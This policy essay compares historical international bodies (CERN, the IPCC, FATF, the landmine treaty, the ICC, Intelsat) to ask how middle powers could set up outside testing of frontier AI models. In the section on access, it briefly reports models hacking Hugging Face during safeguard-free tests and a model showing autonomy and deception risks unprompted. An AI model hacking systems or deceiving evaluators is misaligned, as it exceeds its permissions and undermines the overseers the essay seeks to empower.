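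Pierre Auger, a French physicist who directed UNESCO's work in the natural sciences, carried the negotiations forward with Amaldi. Eleven countries signed a provisional agreement in February 1952. The permanent convention, reprinted in Kowarski's *An account of the origin and beginnings of CERN*, dates from July 1953. CERN officially came into being in September 1954 with 12 member states. It did not lay the foundation stone for its first accelerator building until June 1955, and the accelerator started two years later.

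#### What the United States wanted from it

Rabi did insist that the laboratory have an accelerator but no nuclear reactor. His model was Brookhaven, a New York laboratory run jointly by nine universities, which had both, and many Europeans assumed he was recommending both. He expected a reactor to divide the members, because each government would want to protect its own atomic industry and its private dealings with Washington. Krige points out in *Cern's Early History Revisited* that a reactor would also have excluded West Germany, because the Allies still banned reactor construction there.

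West German membership was central to American policy. The United States wanted West Germany to recover as a barrier to communism, but within European institutions that would limit its independence. In August 1948 the American military government had refused to let scientists in Göttingen order a fairly small accelerator, yet less than two years later Rabi proposed that Germans share a much larger one. France had its own reasons to agree, because a month before the Florence conference its foreign minister, Robert Schuman, had proposed putting French and German coal and steel under joint control.

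Krige identifies scientific and military interests as well. American officials believed that the United States was better at applying discoveries than at making them, and that radar, penicillin and the atomic bomb had all depended on foreign research. In early 1950 President Truman committed the country to developing a hydrogen bomb, and the physicist Edward Teller wanted at least a quarter of American physicists on war work. Europeans could meanwhile do basic research that Americans could read. An open laboratory would also let American visitors discreetly learn what Soviet and other foreign scientists were capable of.

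The United States therefore got much of what it wanted without joining. Rabi's influence is harder to establish. When the provisional agreement was signed, the signatories sent him a message, since published by CERN, about "the project you fathered at Florence". But they had just founded something with a powerful country's support, so they had reason to be generous in their thanks. Schopper, a former head of the laboratory, agrees in the letter *Cern's Early History Revisited* (2005) that the resolution was a milestone but says that it essentially summarised earlier European efforts. Krige replied that he had not meant to assign credit. Rabi most likely removed an obstacle to a plan that others had prepared and were willing to pay for.

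CERN had no authority over anyone outside its own buildings, so it is a better precedent for a joint AI research or testing laboratory than for an inspectorate. But the American contribution to CERN has a close equivalent in AI. A home state could announce that its developers are free to work with a testing body abroad. No other government could offer this, and it would require almost nothing of the home state.

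### The climate panel: government approval and its price

In October 1985 an international group of scientists meeting in Villach, Austria, concluded that warming over the next half-century or so would be greater than any in human history. Mostafa Tolba, the head of the UN Environment Programme (UNEP), had just helped negotiate a treaty on the ozone layer and wanted one on climate. He wrote to the US Secretary of State, George Shultz, asking for American action.

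American agencies disagreed about how to answer. *Explaining the Evolution of the IPCC Structure and Process* (Agrawala, 1997), a study by a former analyst at the panel, describes the dispute. The Environmental Protection Agency and the State Department were open to a treaty but wanted governments to help settle the science first. The White House thought the evidence too weak to justify expensive policies. The Department of Energy objected that the Villach report was not the work of government officials. It may also have resented the report because its own climate assessment had been competing for the same scientists.

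The agencies could all accept an assessment run by governments. The Department of Energy wanted official experts, the White House wanted delay, and the agencies that favoured a treaty wanted other governments involved. The United States also wanted to keep Tolba from dominating the climate negotiations as he had those on ozone, so it favoured having the World Meteorological Organization (WMO) as UNEP's partner.

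The WMO's governing bodies adopted the idea of a climate panel in May and June 1987, under strong American influence. The United States never formally submitted its agencies' detailed design, partly because its own representative at the WMO opposed it. The WMO's secretary-general sent out a slightly modified version of the design in March 1988, and the panel first met that November. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Creating the IPCC* attributes the American position partly to alarm at outspoken scientists at a Toronto conference in June 1988. The conference took place a year after the WMO's decision, so it cannot have been the original cause, but a wish to restrain independent scientists also fits the earlier record.

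The United States kept considerable influence over the climate panel. In *Origin and Design*, a chapter on the panel's history, Skodvin considers control a likely motive for making it intergovernmental. There was no other political forum for discussing climate policy in 1988, and the panel assigned that discussion to a working group on responses, which had an American chairman. The United States reportedly used that position to argue that its domestic measures were effective and that further action was not urgent.

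#### How governments approve a report

The climate panel's member governments decide in a plenary session what the next assessment will cover. Governments and other organisations nominate experts, and the heads of the working groups choose the authors from among them. Writing takes 18 months to two years. Outside experts review the draft, and then governments and the same experts review it again. For one part of the 1995 assessment, 700 experts from 58 countries took part in the first round of review.

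At the end, the governments meet to approve a summary for policymakers line by line, by consensus. They also accept the much longer scientific report behind it, without editing it. The panel had no common rules for reviewing drafts when it wrote its first assessment. It adopted these procedures in 1993, after oil-exporting states and American fossil-fuel lobbyists began to examine its work closely.

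Because approval requires consensus, any government can delay or weaken a sentence. Small island states want stronger warnings about rising seas, oil producers prefer to emphasise uncertainty, and rich and poor countries disagree over whether a summary should focus on past or future emissions. The session that approved the first assessment, in Sundsvall, Sweden, in August 1990, ended a day late at four in the morning, with delegates shouting at one another around the podium. In July 1995 governments refused to approve a working group's report in which one chapter valued a human life at $1.5 million in rich countries and $150,000 in developing ones.

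The procedure has also become slower. The panel finished its first assessment only 21 months after its first meeting. Skodvin writes that increasingly detailed rules, adopted to defend the panel against charges of political influence, have made the process more complicated and time-consuming. A cycle of several years would probably be too slow for a scientific panel on AI, because frontier models go out of date so quickly.

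The panel probably helped to produce a climate treaty, although the White House had accepted it as a way to postpone one. Bert Bolin, the panel's first chairman, thought that many countries, especially developing ones, would not trust an assessment in which their own people had no part. Fourteen countries from outside the OECD attended the first plenary session, and 98 attended the one in 1995. The panel paid for much of this participation. In 1989 it spent about $254,000 on 85 trips by experts from developing countries. Jean Ripert, who chaired the negotiations for the 1992 climate convention, told Agrawala that the panel had educated many government officials about the problem and made them more ready to negotiate.

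Cautious wording also had a scientific benefit. In 1987, experts at a workshop in Bellagio, Italy, proposed that governments limit warming to 0.1°C per decade. Agrawala considers the evidence for any such general threshold weak and finds the panel's vaguer statements easier to defend. Agrawala suggests approving summaries by a large majority instead of full consensus, so that one or two governments can't hold them up.

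The UN's AI panel borrows the idea of regular assessments from the climate panel, but its members serve as individuals. The climate panel gives governments a say in the wording of its reports, but this doesn't guarantee their lasting commitment, as the United States showed by withdrawing in 2026.

### The money-laundering task force: inspection by peers

The G7 leaders created the Financial Action Task Force (FATF) at their Paris summit in July 1989 to keep drug money out of banks. They invited eight other countries with relevant banks and experience, including Switzerland, Luxembourg and Austria. The European Commission brought the membership to 16. The task force had no founding treaty, a temporary mandate and three full-time staff. Strictly speaking, the G7 governments founded this body, but none of them owned it, and they got most of its later participants to follow its rules without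 giving them full membership.

Within a year the members had agreed on 40 Recommendations for governments, such as making money laundering a crime and requiring banks to identify their customers. The Recommendations are not legally binding. At first members reported on their own progress, and in September 1991 France, Sweden and the United Kingdom volunteered to let other members examine them. By 1993 nearly all the members had made laundering drug money a crime, according to FATF's thirtieth-anniversary history, *Financial Action Task Force* (2019). Members kept renewing FATF's temporary mandate for 30 years, then made it open-ended in 2019.

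#### Mutual evaluation

In a mutual evaluation, a team of experts from other governments studies a country's laws and visits its officials. Since 2013, these teams have given two sets of ratings. One is for technical compliance, whether the country has the laws and institutions that each Recommendation requires. The other is for effectiveness, how well those laws work, judged against 11 goals such as making good use of financial intelligence.

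All the countries in the task force's wider network can comment on the draft report. A plenary meeting discusses and approves the report, and countries then have another chance to challenge its quality or consistency before publication. Afterwards, the government under review reports what it has corrected and can ask for better ratings.

The task force added the second set of ratings because its earlier evaluations had given countries credit for passing laws, and many had copied the Recommendations into law without applying them. Some supervisors, for instance, never checked whether banks were identifying the real owners of companies. An AI body that only asked whether a country had a testing law could expect the same result.

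#### Listing

A poor evaluation can lead to public listing. Under its 2019 criteria, the task force reviewed a country that failed to comply properly with 20 or more of the 40 Recommendations, or that had low ratings on six or more of the 11 goals. It could also review a country that refused to publish its evaluation promptly or that a member had nominated because of a particular risk.

The review group then asked the government for a high-level political commitment and agreed on a plan with deadlines. A country that made the commitment went on what bankers call the grey list while it carried out the plan. If the country failed to make progress, the task force could ask all countries to examine transactions with it more carefully. As a last step, the task force could call for countermeasures to protect the financial system. By 2020 it had done this only against Iran and North Korea.

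The first lists, in 2000 and 2001, named 23 countries and territories. The members added no names after 2002. Once every country had come off the lists, the members suspended the process, largely because the World Bank and the International Monetary Fund had strongly criticised it. They set up a new system in 2007 and changed it in 2010.

#### Whether listing changes what states do

By February 2019 the task force had reviewed 81 countries under its newer process and publicly named 69. Of those, 44 (64%) had made the required reforms and left the list. Its history presents this as proof of success, but some of these countries might have reformed without being listed.

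Morse (2019), in *Blacklists, Market Enforcement, and the Global Regime to Combat Terrorist Financing*, tested the effect statistically and reported that international banks moved money away from listed countries and that listing significantly increased the number of states with laws against financing terrorism. Morse argues that banks treat the list as information about risk, so governments change their laws to keep their access to capital.

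In the working paper *FATF blacklists don't work the way you think they do*, Case-Ruchala and Nance (2020) challenged the result about banks. Morse's model included several other characteristics of each country, and leaving out observations with incomplete data on them reduced the sample from 3,288 observations to 656, and the number of listed countries from 47 to 10. When Case-Ruchala and Nance removed those characteristics from the model but kept the small sample, the effect on banks remained. When they ran the same simple comparison on all 47 listed countries, the effect disappeared. They also found no effect on cross-border portfolio investment, which investors can usually sell faster than they can withdraw bank deposits.

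This is good evidence that the ten countries were unrepresentative, but weaker evidence that listing never affects banks, because the larger comparison does not control for other differences that vary over time. It also does not undermine Morse's result about legislation. Governments may change their laws because they fear losing money, whether or not investors would leave, or because listing embarrasses them in front of other governments. Russia and Israel were on the first list in 2000 and became full members in 2003 and 2018 respectively.

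The evidence that listing gets laws passed is therefore stronger than the evidence for any particular explanation of why it does. Whether the laws reduce money laundering is a separate question. In evaluations completed by 2019, 44% of countries were rated low at preventing criminals from hiding behind companies and trusts, and another 46% were rated only moderate.

#### Rules made by a few for many

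The task force now has 40 members, according to the Austrian Ministry of Finance's *Financial Action Task Force*. In 2019 its wider network covered 205 countries and territories, most of which take part through nine regional bodies. These bodies carry out evaluations and can contribute to policy, but the task force says it is the only organisation that sets the standards and is the arbiter of how countries apply them.

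A country outside the task force can legally ignore a Recommendation, but it risks a public warning to every bank it deals with. In March 2019 the UN Security Council urged all states to implement the Recommendations. It also made one of their principles binding, so every state must treat financing terrorism as a crime even without a link to a specific attack. Most governments had no vote when the task force first adopted the rules they now have to follow.

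The burden also falls unevenly. In its own history, the task force says that countries with small financial sectors had often given priority to employment, education or health, and it counts as an achievement that listing made them commit resources to fighting money laundering. A finance minister in one of those countries might reasonably see this as rich states deciding how a poor one should spend its budget. Banks can add to the burden by refusing whole groups of customers to avoid risk. The task force discourages this but does not control it.

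Defenders of the money-laundering task force can answer that launderers look for the country with the weakest controls, so one government's neglect exposes banks in every other country. The members also submitted to evaluation before they demanded it of others, and they have admitted large developing countries, including Brazil, China and India. These are fair replies to the charge of hypocrisy, but most of the countries under the rules still have only an indirect say in them.

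States with frontier AI companies or respected testing institutes could start in the same way, by evaluating how well each of them oversees its own developers. This would require neither a treaty nor foreign inspectors inside companies. The task force's listing of countries would be harder to copy. Listing puts pressure on countries because almost all of them depend on banks in the member states, so an AI group would need something that outsiders depend on as much, such as advanced chips or a large market.

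### What the sponsors gave and what they kept

| | CERN | Climate panel | Money-laundering task force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who proposed it | European physicists; the United States moved the 1950 resolution | American agencies, working through the WMO | G7 leaders |
| Who paid | European member states | The two UN agencies and contributions from governments | Member governments |
| Who joined | 12 European states at the founding, without the United States | Open to all members of the two agencies; 98 countries from outside the OECD attended in 1995 | 15 states and the European Commission at first; 40 members now |
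| Time from the first formal decision to working | About 7 years to the first accelerator | About 3 years to the first assessment | Under 1 year to the first rules; about 2 to the first evaluations |
| What the sponsor could still control | Nothing formally; it had influenced the choice of equipment | The wording of summaries, by withholding consent, and at first the group on responses | Rules, evaluations and listings, jointly with other members |

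CERN received American consent, a resolution that gave UNESCO a reason to convene governments, and advice on what to leave out. The climate panel received a structure that hesitant officials could accept, help from American scientists, and the influence of the United States as the UN's largest funder. The G7 countries gave the money-laundering task force a political mandate and later used the influence of their financial markets to support it. They also agreed to be examined by other governments.

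The sponsors kept more control over bodies that could impose larger burdens on them. CERN made no rules for anyone, so the United States could stay outside. Climate science might lead to expensive limits on American energy use, and the United States secured a climate panel in which it could block individual sentences. The G7 governments would have to obey the money-laundering rules, and they joined the task force that made them. Three cases can only suggest a pattern, but they imply that a home state willing to encourage an AI research laboratory from outside would probably insist on a vote in any body that inspected its companies.

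The task force was also the fastest to produce results, and it had few founders and no treaty to ratify. Much of the later criticism of its legitimacy comes from the decision to set it up that way. The climate panel has been open to every government from the start and has spent a large part of its small budget on helping them attend.

### The bodies that failed

All three organisations survived, which is much of the reason historians have written about them. A body that closes after a few years leaves fewer records and no anniversary publications, and one that governments discussed but never created leaves even less. The recorded examples therefore make government encouragement look more successful than it is.

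This can make a useless method look effective. Suppose governments promote 20 bodies and stay in the background in 15 cases, and a fifth of the bodies survive whatever the sponsor does. Three of the 15 will survive, along with one of the other five. Someone who studied only the four survivors would see that the sponsor stayed in the background in three cases and might conclude that this helped, although it made no difference.

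Some bodies similar to those above failed. In July 1986, after the Villach meeting, UNEP, the WMO and an international council of scientific unions set up the Advisory Group on Greenhouse Gases. It had six distinguished members, including Bolin, but no budget and no duty to report even to its sponsors' governing bodies. One member had to get money from an American foundation to hold two workshops. The group last met in 1990, the year of the climate panel's first assessment.

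The advisory group is a useful comparison because it shared a subject, two sponsors and a future chairman with the panel that replaced it. The comparison suggests that expert reputation is not enough if governments have no part in the work. But the panel also had American support, which the advisory group lacked, so the comparison cannot show whether government participation or American support mattered more.

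American support was not enough either. Blackwell's synopsis of a later book by Krige lists CERN among the institutions that Americans supported in postwar Europe, alongside a "European MIT" that was never established. To test how often encouragement works, we would need a list of every body that governments proposed in a given period, what each sponsor offered, and what became of it. Without such a list, the three successes show that encouragement can work and help explain how. A government should estimate its own chance of success at well below what these three cases would suggest.

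## Founding a body without the United States or China

On 21 September 2026, the leaders of Norway and Finland published *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models*, an attempt by states without frontier companies to start work on an international AI body. By then, 21 leaders from 20 countries had signed it, as had Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission. No American or Chinese leader signed. Two earlier coalitions also went ahead without the largest powers, one to ban anti-personnel landmines in 1997 and the other to create the International Criminal Court in 1998.

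### The Norwegian and Finnish call

The coalition came together quickly. Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, said Mark Carney of Canada answered his message within ten minutes, agreeing to join, according to Reporter.gr's *Το «Group Chat» των ισχυρών του κόσμου για να μπουν κανόνες*, which relays the Wall Street Journal's reporting.

The text, published by the President of the Republic of Finland, makes one demand each of companies, governments and the UN's members:

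1. Companies should develop transparent safety protocols. These should include mandatory testing before release and independent evaluation, with enough access for qualified evaluators to assess the risks.
2. Governments and regional organisations should coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents. They should also make sure that every region has access to scientific expertise and evaluation it can trust.
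3. UN member states should build on existing mechanisms and "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when models cross capability thresholds.

The first demand depends partly on the second, because a company can adopt a test but can't make it mandatory for its competitors. Leaders who signed the third demand agreed only to consider an institution and could still decide against one. The cautious wording probably helped attract signatures, but it also makes the number of signatories a poor guide to how many would ratify a charter.

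The signatories may not have the same institution in mind. Støre compared it to the IAEA, Anews reported, although both nuclear superpowers were among the IAEA's founders. Carney has proposed a global body for "technological stability" that would help set rules and limits. The Financial Stability Board, which he used to chair, may be his model. There, finance ministries, central banks and regulators coordinate without a treaty like the IAEA's.

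Support has grown since the launch. Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, counted 21 countries and the Commission a day later. The UN's technology envoy, Amandeep Singh Gill, quoted in Head Topics' *UN Secretary-General to Host AI Safety Summit in Barbados*, put the total at 32 states and the Commission by the weekend before the November summit. France was not on the launch list, and it is unclear whether it has joined since. Eleven of the first 20 countries were European, not counting Türkiye. None was Latin American, and India, Japan and South Korea were also absent. Kenya and South Africa signed both this call and the agreement on China's WAICO, so at least some governments see no need to choose between them.

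Leaders from 31 countries attended an online follow-up meeting on 28 October, according to Calea Europeană's *Dan Neculăescu* (2026). Cotidianul's *Ministrul Dan Neculăescu*, citing the Norwegian government's website, reported that experts from interested states will now look at ways to make AI safer and discuss possible international mechanisms. Romania offered to contribute expertise to thematic groups, which is a modest offer but better evidence of a government's commitment than a signature.

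AlgorithmWatch, a civil rights organisation in Berlin, thinks the approach is too slow. Its director, Matthias Spielkamp, argued in cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI* that governments are losing control of companies rather than of a technology, and that a global agreement would take years to negotiate. He wants the EU and the United States to enforce European legislation and the laws against hacking now, with prison sentences for executives or fines in the billions. This is good advice for Brussels and Washington, but it doesn't help Kenya or Iceland much, since neither could easily collect such a fine from a Californian company.

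### Paris and Barbados

France gathered its own coalition on 9 November at a meeting that ended with the Paris Call for AI Security. Seven companies took part, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral AI. The version published by the Prime Minister of Canada, *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026), opens with the signatories' shared interest in AI that is both safe and "widely available to all".

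The Paris text is more detailed than the September call. ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026) reports that governments, developers and researchers agreed to build a common framework for evaluating models, using the work of the existing network of national testing institutes. The evaluations would focus on cyberattacks, loss of control, and nuclear, radiological, biological and chemical risks. Signatories would publish non-sensitive results in a standard format and collect them in a public repository. Developers promised to make their models interruptible and to let qualified independent experts evaluate them. Governments promised confidential channels for whistleblowers and clearer rules on who is liable for large-scale harm, including cross-border harm.

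Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) noted that the French presidency's statement gave no timetable or penalties. A developer could therefore sign and then dispute whether any evaluator is qualified. Still, the companies have publicly accepted outside evaluation in principle, and a founder could hold them to that when negotiating a charter.

António Guterres went further in his opening speech in Barbados on 23 November, calling for a framework with independent oversight within a year. In the UN's account of the close of the summit, which dpa-AFX carried, he called on states only "to begin discussions" on such a framework. Noroeste's *Guterres advierte que la IA traerá un cambio histórico de poder* lists what the framework would include: shared safety measures, common approaches to testing, clear safeguards and standards, basic transparency requirements, independent evaluation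 and oversight of advanced models, and help for countries to put these into practice.

Gill had said beforehand that the framework would be neither a treaty nor a regulation, and that the summit would not negotiate an outcome. The framework is meant to give countries a structure for building their own safety institutions. EconoTimes' *UN chief calls for global oversight of artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that Guterres wanted countries to use comparable evaluations and common terminology while keeping different national approaches. He has also proposed a global fund to build AI capacity. His plan could therefore achieve its aims without creating an inspectorate, so a government that wants one shouldn't wait for the UN framework to supply it.

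Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados and co-host of the summit, was more specific about what small states need. When an interviewer asked whether a frontier company should pay if one of its agents hacked a Barbadian bank, and whether her government should have an "off button" to cut access to the company's models in an emergency, she said yes to both. She also said that small states often have no chance to contribute to the rules that affect them. According to Noroeste, 111 of the countries at the UN's first Global Dialogue in July had never taken part in any discussion on AI.

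So far governments have followed up mostly with meetings, and Guterres is about to leave office. He has said he will advise his successor to give particular attention to controlling AI, Mediafax reported, but the successor is free to set other priorities.

### How Washington, Beijing and London responded

President Trump rejected the idea the day after the September call, telling the General Assembly that the United States would refuse any "globalist" scheme to control AI. Støre complained that Trump seemed to care only about beating China.

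American officials have nevertheless attended the meetings. The US Treasury Secretary took part in the Paris discussion, according to ABC Color, and the UN expected a senior American diplomat in Barbados. The United States gives up nothing by attending, and it hears what others are planning. Middle powers can also ask the American officials there which kinds of testing Washington could tolerate.

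China did not sign the September call. It has its own organisation, WAICO, and prefers to discuss oversight within the UN, where it can count on support from many developing countries. The UN expected Chinese experts to come to Barbados. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* describes the Global Dialogue in July as the first international AI forum in which all 193 UN members took part. China would probably find it easier to join a body that grew out of the UN process than one founded by a mostly European group.

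Britain was also missing from the September list, but it has since offered practical help, and its testers would be more useful to a Norwegian-led body than another signature. Prime Minister Andy Burnham joined the Paris meeting, proposed to contribute the expertise of the AI Security Institute, and wants to make AI a leading subject of Britain's G20 presidency in 2027. Three days later, British and Norwegian ministers met and said they would share testing methods between the institute and its counterpart, AI Norway. The Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence* says they would also look for ways for their countries' initiatives to support each other.

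### The landmine treaty of 1997

In May 1996 a UN conference on conventional weapons ended without a ban on anti-personnel mines, because it worked by consensus and several military powers objected. That October Lloyd Axworthy, Canada's foreign minister, closed a meeting of sympathetic governments in Ottawa by inviting them to return in December 1997 to sign a ban. Austria wrote the draft and Norway hosted the final negotiations. A network of charities, the International Campaign to Ban Landmines, kept up public pressure.

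The negotiators agreed that a two-thirds majority could settle disputed points, so no government had a veto. The United States asked for an exception for the Korean peninsula and more time to comply. The others refused, and the United States was not among the 122 states that signed in December. The treaty came into force in March 1999, and more than 160 countries have joined, but the United States, Russia and China have not.

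The treaty has had a fairly clear effect on its members, which have destroyed more than 55 million stockpiled mines. The campaign's monitors recorded about 9,000 casualties worldwide from mines and other explosive remnants in 1999 and roughly 3,500 in 2013, though wars in Syria, Yemen, Myanmar and Ukraine later pushed the number up again.

The Mine Ban Treaty's effect on non-members is harder to show. Legal trade in anti-personnel mines has almost disappeared, probably in part because most of the world's armies stopped buying them. But the United States had banned exports in 1992, five years before the treaty, so the treaty was not the only cause. American policy on use moved towards the treaty in 2014, when President Obama limited use to the Korean peninsula. President Trump removed the limit in 2020, and President Biden restored it in 2022 but agreed to send mines to Ukraine two years later.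 The treaty gave Americans who opposed mines a standard to cite, but it could not make a president follow it. Russia, also a non-member, has laid mines on a huge scale in Ukraine since 2022.

In 2025, Russia's war led Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland, which all border Russia, to give notice that they would leave the treaty. Finland had joined only in 2012, and its withdrawal took effect in January 2026. Alexander Stubb, the Finnish president who would launch the AI call with Støre that September, defended the decision by pointing out that Russia was outside the treaty and used mines itself. Norway also borders Russia, but it stayed in. The two sponsors of the AI call therefore disagree about whether to keep a ban that a dangerous neighbour ignores.

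An AI agreement among middle powers might be easier to keep, because few of them would give up a capability they already have. Estonia, which had mines to renounce, has no frontier model. But the United States or China could tempt a member to leave by offering better access to models or chips, and the founders could offer little to keep that member unless membership brought benefits of its own.

### The International Criminal Court

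The International Criminal Court tries individuals for genocide, crimes against humanity, war crimes and aggression. About 60 "like-minded" governments pushed for an independent court, and a Canadian diplomat, Philippe Kirsch, chaired the main negotiating committee. At the Rome conference in July 1998, 120 states voted for the court's charter, 7 voted against and 21 abstained. The conference did not record individual votes, but the United States, China and Israel said they had opposed the text. The court opened in July 2002 after 60 countries had ratified the charter, and it had 125 members at the start of 2025.

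In Rome, the United States did not want the court to try Americans without the US government's consent. The majority decided that the court could also try citizens of non-members for crimes committed on a member's territory. This kept the principle of equal treatment, but the United States responded to the court as a threat.

President Clinton signed the International Criminal Court's charter in his last weeks in office, but George W. Bush's administration announced in 2002 that the United States would not ratify it. Congress then authorised the president to use "all means necessary" to free Americans detained by the court. The United States also pressed about a hundred governments to promise never to hand Americans over. Relations later improved for a while. In 2005 the United States let the Security Council refer the killings in Darfur to the court, and in 2011 it voted to refer Libya.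 A powerful non-member may work with a body it dislikes when their aims coincide.

The American sanctions of 2025 against the International Criminal Court show how much a powerful state can do to a body it never joined. In February Trump ordered sanctions over the court's investigations of American and Israeli conduct, and by the end of the year they applied to eleven judges and prosecutors. Sanctioned officials lost bank cards and accounts with American companies. The Associated Press reported that the chief prosecutor, Karim Khan, had lost his Microsoft email account, although Microsoft said it had not stopped serving the court. In October the court decided to replace Microsoft's office software with a German alternative.

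The International Criminal Court has survived without the United States or China as members, and governments still send it suspects. The Philippines, a former member, surrendered its ex-president Rodrigo Duterte in March 2025. But the court has no police, and other governments have ignored its warrants. Mongolia, a member, did not arrest Vladimir Putin when he visited in 2024.

An AI testing body would be more exposed to sanctions than the court. Judges can work with different software, but testers need advanced chips, cloud services and the models themselves, and American companies supply most of these. Before founders decide to ignore American objections, they should find out which of the body's suppliers an American order could cut off.

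### Why access matters more for AI

A ban on landmines can spread without the agreement of the countries that make them, because each member can destroy its own mines and refuse to buy more. Canada can do this without access to Russian factories. An AI testing body, however, has to examine models that belong to someone else, and how much it can learn depends on the kind of model.

Any competent laboratory can test a model if the developer has published its weights. If the developer only sells access, testers can query the model as customers, but the developer may close their accounts, and its filters may hide what the underlying model can do. If the model is unreleased, testers need cooperation from the developer, whose home state can forbid it.

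Some of the worst incidents of 2026 involved models in internal tests. Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey point out in *Access is Not Safety* that the OpenAI models that hacked Hugging Face were being tested with their safeguards down. A middle-power body that examined only products on sale would not have seen that test, though it could have studied the incident afterwards if OpenAI had shared its records.

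The American order that led Anthropic to switch off Mythos 5 in June shows how quickly a developer's home state can withdraw access. Ten days earlier, the company had opened the model, which has advanced hacking skills, to European organisations such as the EU's cybersecurity agency so they could find weaknesses in their own systems. Until Washington lifted the order, Europe could only ask for access, and an international tester would have been in the same position.

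Thirty-two states are more than enough to fund a laboratory, but money can't replace access. Middle powers therefore need a way to get access, or a task that doesn't require it.

### What middle powers can bargain with

#### Market access

Emmanuel Macron wants developers to accept the Paris principles before they are allowed to sell their products. Mottley makes a similar argument, as does *The case for United Nations leadership on AI*, by the development writer Anthony Ohemeng-Boamah in the Mail & Guardian. Ohemeng-Boamah adds that governments control public contracts, energy and data infrastructure, and could also make access to these depend on independent evaluation.

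The threat of losing access to the coalition's market works if that market is worth more to the developer than the cost of complying. Suppose, with invented figures, that a developer earns 100 a year in the coalition's countries, and that testing and a later release would cost it 45. It will accept the test and keep the other 55. If its home state then threatens a penalty of 60 for showing the model to foreigners, complying would cost 105, which is more than the developer earns there, so it would do better to leave.

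The EU is large enough to try this, and its AI Act already gives it the legal means. Barbados is too small to do it alone, but it could adopt the same condition as the EU, so that developers faced one rule in many countries. However, users in those countries would lose the model if the company left. Developers know that a hospital or bank that depends on an American system would ask its government to back down. It is easier to enforce a condition on new models, announced in advance, than to ban a model that people already use.

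#### Chip supply chains

Some middle powers control parts of the supply chain that neither the United States nor China can easily replace. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips, and it buys their optics from Zeiss in Germany. The Dutch and German governments both signed the September call. Japan, which took part in the Paris meeting, makes many of the chemicals and tools that chip factories need.

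These countries could in theory make exports conditional on inspections, but the threat would be expensive to carry out and hard to believe. ASML's machines contain American parts, which gives Washington leverage over the company, and the Netherlands and Germany rely on American military protection. Refusing to sell would also take time to work, because it would limit future factories but leave existing data centres running. These countries could more safely use their position to obtain information, for instance by requiring buyers to report where advanced equipment and chips end up.

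#### Testing skill

Skilled testers get access to a model when its developer finds their work useful. Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey report that Mythos 5 behaved alarmingly during cyber testing in July, and that the British AI Security Institute said it had never before seen risks around autonomy and deception appear so clearly in the real world without specific prompting. The institute could assess the model and warn other governments about it even though the developer is American.

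Other countries can build such skill without anyone's permission by practising on open-weight models. Their institutes also have to produce results that others accept. Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, supported more exchange on risk assessment after the Paris meeting but stressed that states could take different approaches to supervising models. That is reasonable for laws, but if tests also differed, a developer could cite whichever country's result it liked best. The common framework promised in Paris is therefore a good first project for a middle-power body, and it would give countries a test to write into their conditions of sale.

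#### Pooled development

Middle powers could also build a frontier model of their own. Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey contributed to a 2026 policy memo that calls mid-sized economies like Sweden's "AI bridge powers". The memo proposes that such countries pool computing power, energy, talent and data in a multinational partnership. Otherwise, it says, they can adopt foreign systems and depend on the states that control them, or limit adoption and risk falling behind economically and militarily.

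A few countries would start the partnership and share its costs, its models and the main decisions. Sweden could contribute low-carbon electricity, researchers and investors, while others brought larger data centres or specialised data. Distributed training lets data centres in several countries work on the same model, so the members would not need one enormous site. They could inspect the models at every stage, including training, which testers of a finished product cannot do.

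The main obstacle is computing power. Europe has about a tenth of the operational AI computing power of the United States, and Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey expect a substantial gap until at least 2030. If, for illustration, a leading American training run used 5% of American capacity, Europe would need about half of its own capacity to match it. Private companies own much of that capacity and use it for other work. Nobody has yet demonstrated newer distributed training methods at the scale of the largest models, and the partnership would still have to buy its chips from others.

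Adding another frontier developer could also reduce safety by speeding up the race, and governments under pressure to catch up may cut corners as companies do. Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey concede that a partnership would not favour safety by default, though they think its members would have more freedom to put trustworthiness before speed. Even a successful partnership would let its members inspect only their own model. It could strengthen their negotiating position by giving them an alternative to American systems, but probably not before the 2030s. A government that wants outside testing of today's frontier models would do better to spend first on testers and a common condition of sale.

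## Satellites, internet names and chemicals: earlier bodies for technology in private hands

Governments have set up international bodies for privately held technology before. In 1964 the United States and its allies founded Intelsat, a consortium that owned a worldwide communications satellite system, and let an American company run it. In 1998 the US government handed the coordination of internet names to ICANN, a private non-profit, and supervised it for the next 18 years. The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 opened thousands of commercial chemical plants to international inspectors. Only the chemical treaty lets inspectors check what companies make, but all three arrangements depended on companies accepting terms that a government had promoted.

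### Intelsat: an American company as manager and majority owner

In 1960 AT&T, which carried almost all international telephone calls from the United States, told the federal regulator that it wanted to build a worldwide satellite system. *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (William MacAskill and Rose Hadshar, Forethought, 2025) explains why the US government wanted a different one. AT&T was working on medium-altitude satellites, which move across the sky and need expensive ground stations to track them. Its system would have suited the busy route between America and Europe. But President Kennedy's government wanted to reach developing countries before the Soviet Union did, and the armed forces wanted simple, portable ground stations. Satellites that stay above one point on the equator served both aims better.

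American officials disagreed about who should own the system. The Defense Department preferred a private company because it expected legislation to take longer. The State Department wanted public ownership so that it could negotiate with other governments, and the Justice Department worried about monopoly. Congress compromised in 1962 by creating the Communications Satellite Corporation (COMSAT), a privately owned company that began work in February 1963, according to COMSAT (1978). Telephone and telegraph companies received half the shares and the public the other half. The president appointed three of its 15 directors.

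#### Shares and votes

The UK Foreign Office's *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (1966) reproduces the founding agreement of August 1964, which gave each member a quota. The quota set how much the member paid, how much of the satellites it owned and how many votes it had. COMSAT had 61%, Britain 8.4%, France and West Germany 6.1% each, Canada 3.75%, Australia 2.75%, Italy 2.2%, and Japan and Switzerland 2% each. Ten other countries shared the remaining 5.7%. The members expected the system to cost $200 million, so COMSAT owed $122 million and Vatican City, the smallest owner, owed $100,000.

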